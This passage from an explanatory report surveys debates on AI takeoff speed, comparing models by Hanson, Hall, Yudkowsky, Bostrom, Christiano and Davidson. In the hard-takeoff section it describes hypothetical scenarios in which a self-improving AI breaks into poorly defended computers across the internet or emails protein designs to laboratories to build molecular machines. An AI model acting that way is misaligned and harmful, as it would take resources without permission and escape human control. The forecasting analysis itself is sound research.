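Tomasik doubts that progress would speed up once AI matches human researchers. Being able to read its own source code would help an AI improve itself, but people can already read the source code of today's AI, and they are much smarter than the systems they improve. It is usually easier to improve something far dumber than yourself than something as smart as you are. If anything, Tomasik argues, AI should be improving explosively now, while people smarter than it are working on it. He compares today's AI to a company chasing the market leader. Such a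 company knows what to aim for and can copy the leader's designs, whereas an AI that has caught up with people has no such model to follow.

If improvements become harder around human level, beta in the equation would be higher there, or *k* lower, than the earlier record suggests. That would considerably strengthen the case for a gradual takeoff. But this is a conjecture, and it depends on how much AI developers have gained from having human intelligence to imitate.

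Tomasik also points out that a slow exponential can stay behind a straight line for a long time. This matters less when the AI equals the research community, because it then adds as much each year as the people do. Its exponential starts level with their straight line and is ahead from then on. It starts behind only if researchers hand the work over too early, or if the work gets harder just as they hand it over.

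His other examples come from the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of sudden takeoff. Average IQ scores rose steadily for a century as people found better ways to think and teach, but the rise didn't accelerate. Computers made engineers more productive for decades, but Moore's law didn't accelerate, because chips became harder to design. Both are feedback loops in which growing difficulty absorbed the gains. They show that a feedback loop need not accelerate, though in both cases the thing being improved didn't replace the people improving it.

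### Many small insights

Hanson mainly argues against what he calls a local explosion, in which a small team with one AI finds a powerful innovation, keeps it secret, and outgrows the rest of the world economy within days to months. He compares this to the plot of a super-villain comic book. Muehlhauser quotes Hanson's fullest list of objections, a paragraph of fifteen from Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*.

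Hanson writes that in sixty years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture has mattered only modestly for its performance, and that improvements in algorithms seem to follow improvements in hardware. He thinks brains resemble cities and economies, where a lot of capable detail matters more than the overall plan. Tomasik quotes Hanson as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

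Other objections concern the human precedent that believers in sudden takeoff often cite. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and Hanson thinks humans pulled ahead mainly because they could share culture. The ability to share culture plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have had an enormous effect without a great leap in design. Hanson also argues that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

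If Hanson is right about this, progress will be smooth. Suppose doubling software quality takes a hundred separate improvements of about 0.7% each. No single discovery then makes much difference, and a team that keeps one to itself gains a lead of about 0.7%. An AI would have to be better at finding hundreds of different kinds of improvement before it could get far ahead.

The evidence is weaker than the list makes it look. A commenter complained that the underlying citations don't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser, who had posted the passage with approval, agreed. Hanson also wrote that new proposals for AI architectures were becoming rarer, but the transformer, the basis of modern language models, appeared the following year. This counts against the idea that architecture had stopped mattering, but it is hardly a refutation, since language models needed years of further work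 and far more hardware before they could do much research.

Hanson (2023) argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* that a local explosion needs three things, each of them rare: a very lumpy technical advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. But these conditions may not be independent. As one reader observed, an AI able to improve itself might meet the first two at once.

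Progress that comes from small insights could still be fast, because researchers who think fast enough could find all hundred improvements in a month. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later forecast by Hanson that the world economy will probably go through a transition of about a decade some time in the next few centuries. After that it may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years today. But he disputes that one project could do this by itself within weeks.

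### One AI against an economy

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), Hall estimates how slowly an AI working alone would improve itself. He estimates that 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science and supposes that together they improve AI at about the rate of Moore's law, so each contributes an improvement of 0.002% a year. At that rate, a single AI of human ability that spent all its time improving itself would need about 35,000 years to double its ability.

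Hall argues that the AI would do much better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware every year with its salary. As the AI improved, it might become good enough to design its own chips, but the companies that sell chips would be improving too, and buying from them would remain the better deal. Any AI that tried to improve alone would fall steadily behind the market. This would be true even if the AI devoted itself entirely to research and 300 researchers could have done the work of the 30,000, because it would still improve itself by only 0.2% a year. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* makes the more general point that self-improvement gives an AI a compounding lead only if it is faster than every other route to progress.

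Tomasik finds this one of the more convincing arguments against a sudden takeoff. But it applies to a single AI of human ability, and it weakens as the AI approaches parity with the whole research community, because an AI that does half of the world's research can't buy most of its improvements from others.

Hall therefore adds a second scenario. The 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their jobs, start 30,000 copies of it and resign, so that their salaries can pay for the computers. The same money rents more hardware each year, in line with Moore's law, and Hall assumes that software improves equally fast. The workforce then grows about 3.3-fold a year and reaches about five billion human equivalents after a decade. Hall calls this an upper bound, since bottlenecks would slow the growth and the researchers in a field would not really all resign together.

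In the model, research effort grows 3.3-fold a year, with software contributing half of that growth, yet software improves no faster at the end than at the beginning. This requires beta to be twice lambda, so *r*, the ratio of lambda to beta, is one half. With such steep diminishing returns, the number of human researchers would have had to grow 3.3-fold every year to sustain the earlier pace of progress, and a field of 30,000 would have had fewer than one researcher a decade earlier. If a steady 30,000 people had instead produced the same progress, beta would be 0, and with a lambda of 1, software quality would become infinite about fourteen months after AI replaced them. A gradual takeoff needs a beta between these extremes that a plausible history of the field can support.

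### Copies and speed

A laboratory can copy a digital researcher in minutes, and it may be able to run each copy much faster than a person thinks. Tomasik considers this perhaps the strongest argument for a takeoff that looks fast to people, because AI researchers could do many subjective years of research in a few calendar months. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, machines of the same price would run its software a thousand times as fast. The AI could then read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

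Under the parity argument, *S* × *H* already includes the number of copies and their speed. If engineers make an AI a hundred times cheaper to run, the laboratory can run a hundred times as many copies or run them a hundred times as fast, and in the model its research effort rises a hundredfold either way. An AI equal to 30,000 researchers might be 30,000 copies at human speed or 300 copies at a hundred times that speed. Treating the ability to make copies as a further advantage over the research community would count the copies twice.

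Hanson adds that faster minds would cause a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth. The model gives the same result when beta is above lambda, but the jump can be enormous. For example, with a lambda of 1, a beta of 2, fixed hardware and AI doing all the research, software that initially improves by 20% a year would take 45 years to become ten times as good. If the AI suddenly ran a hundred times as fast, this would take less than six months. Growth would then slow down again, but much of a takeoff might already be over. The gradual view has to assume that the AI's speed rises gradually, because only that avoids such a jump.

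The reply about double counting also requires speed and numbers to be interchangeable, and they probably aren't. A single fast researcher avoids most of the duplicated work that keeps lambda below 1. If lambda is 0.6 for extra researchers but 1 for extra speed, the 300 fast copies make progress 6.3 times as quickly as the 30,000 slow ones, although both groups do the same total hours of work.

The parity argument still works if we compare results instead of hours. Fourteen of the fast copies would match the whole community, so parity comes earlier, and at that point AI still adds only one community's worth of progress. But if software improvements mostly make AI faster, the exponent on its effort is closer to 1 than to 0.6. With a beta of 0.9, raising the exponent from 0.6 to 1 raises *r* from 0.67 to 1.1, which is enough to turn a gradual takeoff into a hyperbolic one.

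Another commenter under *Why AI may not foom* noted that when a researcher has to wait for experiments, thinking faster only shortens the time between them. Speed also doesn't make up for missing ability. Hall suspects that an average human mind falls just short of being able to improve itself without limit, and that the scientific community succeeds because its members start from different assumptions and some of them turn out to be right. One very fast mind could spend the equivalent of centuries stuck on a wrong idea, and thousands of identical copies might get stuck on the same one.

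Hall concludes that unlimited feedback needs a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so takeoff would be slower than people imagine. Part of his argument was a forecast that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Instead, programming became one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well. His point about diversity doesn't depend on that forecast.

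Copies of one AI may also benefit from being alike. The world's AI researchers work for rival employers and pursue different goals, and a commenter objected that they are nothing like a single entity. Copies could share goals and results without the secrecy and mistrust that divide laboratories. An hour of their work might then be worth more than an hour of a human researcher's, or less if they all overlook the same mistake, and *S* × *H* doesn't determine which.

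## The case for a hard takeoff

People who expect a hard takeoff object to the parity argument, which treats an AI researcher as one more worker, because an AI can redesign its own mind and no earlier worker could. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes what he considers a typical case. A company, university or government develops an AI until it starts a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off. It might then become superintelligent over months or years, or within days or seconds. At some point it works out how to predict protein structures, emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machines and much faster computers.

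One step of this story is now outdated, since DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without improving itself. But the story depends on the more general assumption that the AI can gain a lot by doing better computer science than its makers. It also depends on the AI being able to do this on computers it already has or can quickly rent, without waiting for new chip factories, and to keep using the gains to improve further until it is far ahead of people. In the model, software quality explodes while hardware grows little or not at all.

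As a teenager, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. By 2013 he expected Moore's law to matter little, because an AI would choose the investments with the fastest returns. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested, comes to about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than a chip factory that returns a hundredfold after a year. He also expected AI to depend more on algorithms than on large amounts of hardware. Language models have needed enormous amounts of hardware, but he had argued that, in that case, an AI running poor algorithms would have more to gain from better ones.

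### Brains that stayed the same

His main argument starts from the fact that people have made all known technological progress with essentially the same brains. Farming, writing and science made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to speed up their neurons. *Hard Takeoff* compares this to collecting the interest on a bond without reinvesting it, so that wealth grows linearly, whereas using the interest to buy more bonds makes it grow exponentially. Yudkowsky argues that if constant brains already produce roughly exponential progress, brains that improve as part of that progress should produce something faster. A commenter pointed out that how much faster depends on the rate of return.

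Yudkowsky once put his argument to Ray Kurzweil, whose chart extended Moore's law, at its usual pace, to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. He asked why minds that powerful would still need as long as human engineers to double the speed of a chip. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the designers' intelligence. That would require lambda to equal beta exactly in the general equation, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this coincidence. Minds that ran a million times as fast as ours would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if they still took eighteen months to produce their next generation of chips.

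He added that if the difficulty curve were steep enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could have improved chips only at a slower than exponential rate, which isn't what happened. That doesn't follow if the number of engineers and their budgets also grew exponentially, as Yudkowsky knew Intel's had. But he noted that computing power doubled in less time than Intel's investment did. This is better evidence for his view than the growth of computing power alone, because in the general equation progress settles at *r* times the growth rate of effort, so *r* is above 1 if progress outpaces effort. However, the evidence concerns only chips, and Intel's spending is an imperfect measure of the effort because Intel also builds on discoveries made elsewhere.

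The record of science as a whole seems less favourable to Yudkowsky's case. The number of papers grows exponentially, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Taken at face value, this suggests a low *r*. He blames the way people do research, saying that bureaucracy wastes good ideas, older scientists resist new ones, and extra staff add little. In the model, this makes lambda low for human crowds, but it could be much higher for an AI spreading onto more hardware, so he denies that a single lambda applies to both. But the same record also fits a high beta, which would slow AI down too, and he admits that the sociology of science isn't his field.

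Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagree partly about method. Hanson prefers to extrapolate measured trends and distrusts new abstractions such as an unobserved "difficulty curve". Yudkowsky cites the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that an observed relation between inflation and unemployment might not hold after a change of policy, because people would adjust their behaviour. Likewise, a trend in chip speeds might not hold if the engineers changed. Yudkowsky concedes that his kind of model is hard to fit to limited data.

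### Better minds instead of more minds

Hanson imagines a future with vast numbers of copied human minds. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out the most important gains. He expects the lowest returns from extra minds, higher returns from larger or faster minds, and the highest from better-designed minds. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human, but neither four nor four thousand of them can do a human's job.

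One argument for a hard takeoff is that *S* × *H* doesn't capture everything that matters about a researcher. With a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.9, takeoff is gradual. But if doubling software quality helps research as much as quadrupling the number of copies, because the AI becomes cleverer as well as cheaper to run, the exponent on software rises from 0.6 to 1.2. This is above beta, so growth becomes hyperbolic.

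Better software might also change how much an AI gains from extra computing. *Hard Takeoff* cites the observation that chess players' rank rises roughly linearly with study, whereas a simple search program needs exponentially more computing to make the same gains. Yudkowsky attributes this to the program searching through raw moves while a grandmaster searches through patterns. If AI research works like this, the exponents improve as the software does, and an equation with constant exponents will underestimate the acceleration. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that the returns on better algorithms are even harder to relate to observation than the returns on brain size.

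### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's example of a process whose behavior changes at a threshold is the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

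Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks and limited the reaction with rods that absorbed neutrons. Each time they pulled a rod out further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. After they pulled one out a final twelve inches, the count kept climbing. The neutron multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

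The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are delayed. The prompt neutrons, which come out at once, had a factor of 0.9946 and couldn't have sustained the reaction by themselves. If their factor alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks that self-improving AI could be "prompt supercritical", because it can use new software without waiting for a factory. He uses the pile to separate three forecasts: a factor below 1 gives a fizzle, one slightly above 1 gives growth like that of the world economy, and a prompt factor far above 1 gives an explosion. He says explicitly that he doesn't mean the pile as an argument by analogy.

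In the model, *r* acts as the multiplication factor. Suppose a laboratory permanently gains 1% more research effort. Its software eventually becomes *r*% better than it would have been, so its AI does *r*% more research, which leads to a further software gain of *r*²%, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which add up to about 1%. If *r* is 2, the gains are 2%, 4%, 8% and so on, and their sum has no limit.

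But crossing the threshold does not necessarily make progress sudden. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach infinity on fixed hardware once AI does all the research.

| Software progress when AI takes over | *r* = 1.05 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.57) | *r* = 2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.3) | No diminishing returns (λ = 1, β = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 167 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| Threefold a year | 30 years | 3 years | 11 months |
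| Tenfold a year | 14 years | 17 months | 5 months |

With an *r* of 2 and software that triples every year, going from ten to a thousand times the starting quality still takes nearly fourteen months. Feedback alone produces a hard takeoff only if diminishing returns are very weak and progress is already very fast, or if the exponents improve along the way. Even then, anyone who measured the growth rate would see it rising, so a takeoff with little warning requires something that the smooth equation leaves out.

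*Hard Takeoff* suggests that a sudden gain in hardware could trigger a hard takeoff. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a very large number of them. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast (a lambda of 0.25), which would still cut the fifty years to five. He adds that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so the AI could go from subcritical to supercritical, as a nuclear pile does when somebody adds more uranium.

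The general equation supports the claim that more hardware speeds up research. But *r* doesn't depend on hardware, so an AI below the threshold stays below it however much hardware is added. The uranium comparison works only if scale changes the exponents, for example because some research methods become possible only with a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky sees almost no way to estimate how likely that is.

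He is more confident about a second kind of break, which comes when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just edit its own code. In the model, AI's share of the research effort would then jump instead of following an S-curve. One commenter thought this requirement weakened the case for a takeoff without warning, since people might get years or decades of notice as AI progressed toward writing textbooks.

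### Bostrom's crossover

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) emphasises growing optimisation power more than a discontinuity. Its formula, in which the rate of progress equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, is equivalent to the general equation. Optimisation power corresponds to $E^{\lambda}$, and recalcitrance is proportional to $S^{\beta-1}$, which stays constant if $\beta$ is 1 and falls as the software improves if $\beta$ is below 1.

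*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives two reasons to expect optimisation power to grow during a takeoff. First, a promising system attracts more money and talent. Later, it reaches the crossover, where much of the optimisation power comes from the AI itself, and self-improvement starts to feed back. Bostrom also thinks that recalcitrance will probably fall. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. He defines a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days and a medium one as taking months to years, so his conclusion also covers some takeoffs that this report counts as soft.

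If the whole research community works on the system, the crossover is the same as parity, and passing it leads to accelerating growth on fixed hardware only if *r* is above 1. Bostrom's argument therefore assumes, contrary to the gradual view, that recalcitrance doesn't rise steeply, and the crossover is no substitute for evidence on that point.

Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include unused hardware and a large store of existing content that an AI could quickly absorb. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* found this evidence weak because both are one-off gains that developers had probably used up already. Continued growth in hardware doesn't set AI apart from other software projects either. Without these reasons, the argument depends mostly on the growth of optimisation power.

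### From chimpanzee to human

The best-known evidence for a jump comes from evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same overall anatomy, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a modest change in brains can make that much difference, a few final changes to an AI might too. On this view, steady work on software does not produce steady gains in *S*. *Hard Takeoff* calls the evidence only a light suggestion, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many small adaptations to add up.

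Yudkowsky later relied more on the claim that evolution shows no sign of diminishing returns. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Brains also grew as their design improved. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, a more efficient design should have led to smaller brains that did the same work. Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that greater intelligence didn't require exponentially more hardware.

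If the model treats natural selection as a constant research effort, and brains improve linearly, beta is 1. With a lambda of 1, an AI that takes over its own improvement then grows exponentially, which is only the boundary of an explosion. Brain size grew somewhat faster than linearly, which would put beta below 1. But Yudkowsky grants that selection for intelligence probably intensified, and that this could explain the whole acceleration. So the record of brain size doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1.

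Brain size is different from research ability, however. If each equal increase in brain size multiplied ability by the same factor, constant selection produced exponential growth in ability, and beta is 0. The argument therefore depends on how much of the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans is due to the brains themselves.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson attributes most of humans' advantage over other primates to the ability to share culture, but evidence of important architectural differences between human and primate brains would influence his view. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) likewise argue that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations, not from innate brainpower. If they are right, the ability to accumulate knowledge was a one-time gain, and an AI that learns from human writing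 already has much of it.

Hanson also offers an explanation for how one species got so far ahead. In a comment under *How is this not a surface analogy?*, he points out that early humans had almost no way to pass useful genes to chimpanzees, so the innovation could spread only as humans did. Rival laboratories, by contrast, can copy each other's ideas. But even if this keeps any one laboratory from getting far ahead, ability could still jump in all of them at about the same time.

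Yudkowsky doesn't think that culture and brains can be separated so neatly. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if sharing knowledge was a threshold people had already crossed. Humans may be only 1% of the way across it, while AIs that could copy complete skills to each other would get much further. He acknowledges that going from no sharing to a little could be worth more than all later sharing, but he finds it implausible that every large threshold lies in the past. His doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the next threshold is close to human level.

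*Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* adds a distinction between what a mind can do and what it could learn to do. Early humans knew almost nothing useful in a modern city, but their capacity to learn may have been close to ours. If so, comparing the achievements of early humans and chimpanzees would miss most of the difference between them. Humanity needed tens of thousands of years to turn that capacity into science. An AI with a similar advantage could start from the existing literature, so the delay might be very short.

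Paul Christiano replies, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that chimpanzees were not selected primarily for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. On this account, chimpanzees are bad at research because there had been little selection for it, and the relevant abilities improved quickly but continuously once selection favored them. In the model, *S* rose smoothly as more effort was directed at research ability. AI developers want useful work from the start, so they should get AI that is weak at research long before they get AI that is strong at it.

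That leaves open whether developers could overlook something simple, as evolution did for so long. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make* thinks that simple changes must have been available to chimpanzees, or humans could hardly have evolved, and that the question is whether people would miss the equivalent in AI. Unlike evolution, developers can search for such changes deliberately, but they mostly look for gains in what they measure. If good research also depends on an ability that is hard to score, such as choosing which problem to work on, laboratories might neglect it for years and then improve it quickly. In that case, AI would become able to do research it couldn't do before, and its earlier scores would have given little warning.

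## The case for smooth progress that grows faster than an exponential

Paul Christiano's view of takeoff starts from the observation that a laboratory able to build an AI researcher as good as the best people could probably have built a slightly worse one earlier. Having the weaker version first rules out a jump in capability. It also shortens the next doubling, because the weaker version helps build the stronger one.

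Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He expects this to happen, and also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year, so on this view annual growth would pass through about 9%, 19% and 41% before reaching 100%. One reader noticed that the four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise the definition would fit any growing economy, since output also doubles over any four years that include a one-year doubling. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so most of Christiano's slow takeoffs would count as moderate for Bostrom.

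Christiano argued that before anyone has AI powerful enough to make the economy grow by 100% a year, somebody will have AI powerful enough to make it grow by 50%. He put the gap at years, not months or decades. He accepted a reader's summary of the reasoning, which was that developers try to make AI as useful as possible but have to trade off qualities such as generality and speed, and the best available combinations improve a little at a time. He expected weaker AI to have changed the world radically by the time the more powerful AI arrives. He thought that believers in a fast takeoff instead pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage.

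A commenter suggested that progress could still jump. Programmers sometimes replace an algorithm with one whose running time grows far more slowly as problems get larger, and the gain could be enormous if such a discovery removed the last obstacle to self-improvement. Christiano asked for an example of such a discovery that had mattered economically, and said that one would change his view a bit and many would change it a lot. The commenter could offer only an unpublished result from a niche field.

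### Shrinking doublings in economic history

Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* finds the same pattern in the past. On the estimates it uses, the world economy took 1,000 years to double after the year 0. The next doublings took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Growth then slowed, but Christiano thought it a better bet that the acceleration would resume, with doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year. He had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. In that sequence, the six-month doubling would end three and a half years after the five-year doubling ended.

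The slowdown is a serious problem for this extrapolation. A commenter pointed out that growth had always been faster after three doublings, but this time it had fallen from around 6% in 1965 to about 3.5% three doublings later. Perhaps the fastest growth is already over. The historical record shows that growth can accelerate for centuries without a jump, but it can't show that AI will restart that acceleration.

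World output is also a poor way to detect a jump in AI. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else, and points out that the AI part may hardly affect the total until AI is close to transforming everything. Suppose the AI part triples every year and the rest grows by 3% a year. Output then grows 2.2-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If the AI part quadruples every year instead, output grows only 1.7-fold in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though both parts of the economy grow smoothly.

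Yudkowsky rejects this picture. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a further reply, that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which quantity to graph. This weakens any claim that a smooth takeoff gives good warning, but not the claim that weaker systems come first.

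### Automating research one task at a time

Christiano's argument gives an order of events but no way to calculate their dates. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, supplied one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them.

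The model multiplies the computing power used to train an AI by the quality of its algorithms to get what Open Philanthropy calls effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on how much more effective compute is needed for full automation than for 20% automation, and on how fast effective compute grows. If full automation needed 10,000 times as much and effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years, or less if AI sped up that growth.

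That feedback runs through three production functions, which *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each turns capital, human labour and effective compute into output, and the output determines how much capital, computing power and automation are available in the next period. All three have a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At infinity they are interchangeable, like human and AI effort in the sum *R* + *SH*. Davidson's functions lie in between, so labour and computing power can partly replace each other.

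As a simplified case, suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one half, that AI does the automated tasks at negligible cost, and that people move to the remaining ones. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)². Research becomes 1.6 times as productive when AI does a fifth of the tasks, four times when it does half, and a hundred times when it does 90%. Productivity rises without a jump, but most of the gain comes near the end because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

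Davidson ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times. The median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, and the median date for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2045. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website, built by the research group Epoch AI, where anyone can change the inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

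The model is now mostly of historical interest as a forecast. Its date looks late to Chan and colleagues, who think full automation of AI research within a few years should be taken seriously, and Davidson considered its neglect of data costs a significant limitation. But a reviewer of *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that introduced the draft, later wrote that the model was still, "unfortunately", the world's best model of takeoff.

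### A simulation that begins after full automation

Two years later, Davidson and Houlden studied what happens once AI can do all AI research. They hold hardware fixed and ask how far AI can improve through software alone. They suppose that a company replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour.

The simulation uses the general equation, except that research effort now combines AI labour *L* with the computing power *C* available for experiments:

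$$E = L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$$

In the central case α is one half, so doubling the labour while *C* stays fixed raises effort by only about 40%. This treatment of experiments is itself disputed. Since *L* is proportional to software quality, each doubling time follows from the one before:

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

Here *p* is λα, the number of doublings in the pace of research for each doubling of labour, and *r* is λα/β, the returns to software research after the discount for fixed experiments. The central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2. With these values, the first doubling after the start is about 3% shorter than the one before it.

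Davidson and Houlden keep the curve from running to infinity by lowering *r* by the same amount after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when software can't improve any further. Progress may therefore accelerate at first, but it starts to slow once *r* falls below 1, well before software reaches its limit.

Three inputs do most of the work.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
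| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible software gains, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after automation divided by its pace in 2020–2024. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of about 10 times. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure was 28. The simulation's equation gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements.

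They base the range for *r* on measurements of progress in computer vision, then make a series of adjustments, largely by judgement. To estimate the possible gains, they compare AI with people. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ computing operations, and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. AI would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as people, or between 100 and a million times given the uncertainty. They then guess how far learning could improve beyond the brain. For example, better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100. Together, all their guesses add a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion.

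### What the simulation adds to the initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. They assume that software supplied half of that progress, so software alone would need six years' worth of improvement to produce three years of overall progress. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

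The table sets their results beside a much simpler calculation, in which software keeps its initial speed-up, with no feedback and no limit.

| | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress: simulation | 57% | 41% |
| At least 3 years: constant speed-up | 60% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress: simulation | 18% | 12% |
| At least 10 years: constant speed-up | 17% | 0% |

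Over a year, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities. Making three years of progress in one year requires a sixfold speed-up, which has about a 60% chance under the assumed range even without the feedback. With the feedback, the simulated futures in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it fades. The feedback matters far more over four months. Making ten years of progress in that time would require a 60-fold speed-up, which is above the top of the range, so it can happen only if progress accelerates after automation.

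The effect of *r* is clearer when the other inputs stay at their medians. On Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software has recently doubled every three months, a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. An eightfold speed-up that stayed constant would give 32 doublings in the first year, or four years of progress. Running their rule with different values of *r* gives these figures:

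| *r* at the start | Software doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 24 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| 2.4 | 82 | 10 |

At the median *r* of 1.2, software progress speeds up by only about a third from its pace just after automation before it slows down. At an *r* of 2.4, it reaches more than fifty times that pace.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the explosive growth in Davidson's earlier work a trivial consequence of knife-edge conditions. This criticism is fair for an equation without limits. With a limit in place, the forecast for a single year is still sensitive to *r*, as the table shows, but it changes gradually as *r* passes 1.

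Two variants make the simulation more realistic. In one, the company has to train each new AI from scratch, so it spends some of its software gains on shortening the training runs. This barely changes the results. The other starts with AI that adds 10% to software progress and lets its contribution grow over five years. In this variant, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, but Davidson and Houlden also raised the median *r* to 1.7 and allowed more room for improvement, because the simulation begins with less advanced software. Davidson told a reader that with those inputs unchanged, the gradual start would make takeoff slower.

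### Guesses in, guesses out

The simulation's most persistent critic accepted that the equations are simple but objected to the inputs. The critic asked why, if nobody knows how far the brain's learning algorithm could be improved, the range was 3 to 30 times and not 300 or three million. The critic also worried that forty pages of equations and probability distributions would make casual readers overestimate how much evidence there was. Another reader thought that the size of the possible gains alone determines whether AI becomes a somewhat better software engineer or something godlike, so an estimate based on guesses about those gains was close to circular.

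Davidson replied that the paper was long because it estimated each input from several angles, while the simulation was four lines of code. He agreed that the guess about fundamental improvements was especially ungrounded, and that a wider range, with more probability on very dramatic explosions, would be reasonable. He also removed the word "exactly" from the claim that the paper evaluated how dramatic the explosion would be. But he defended the calculation because it helped him understand what his guesses implied and let other people try different ones.

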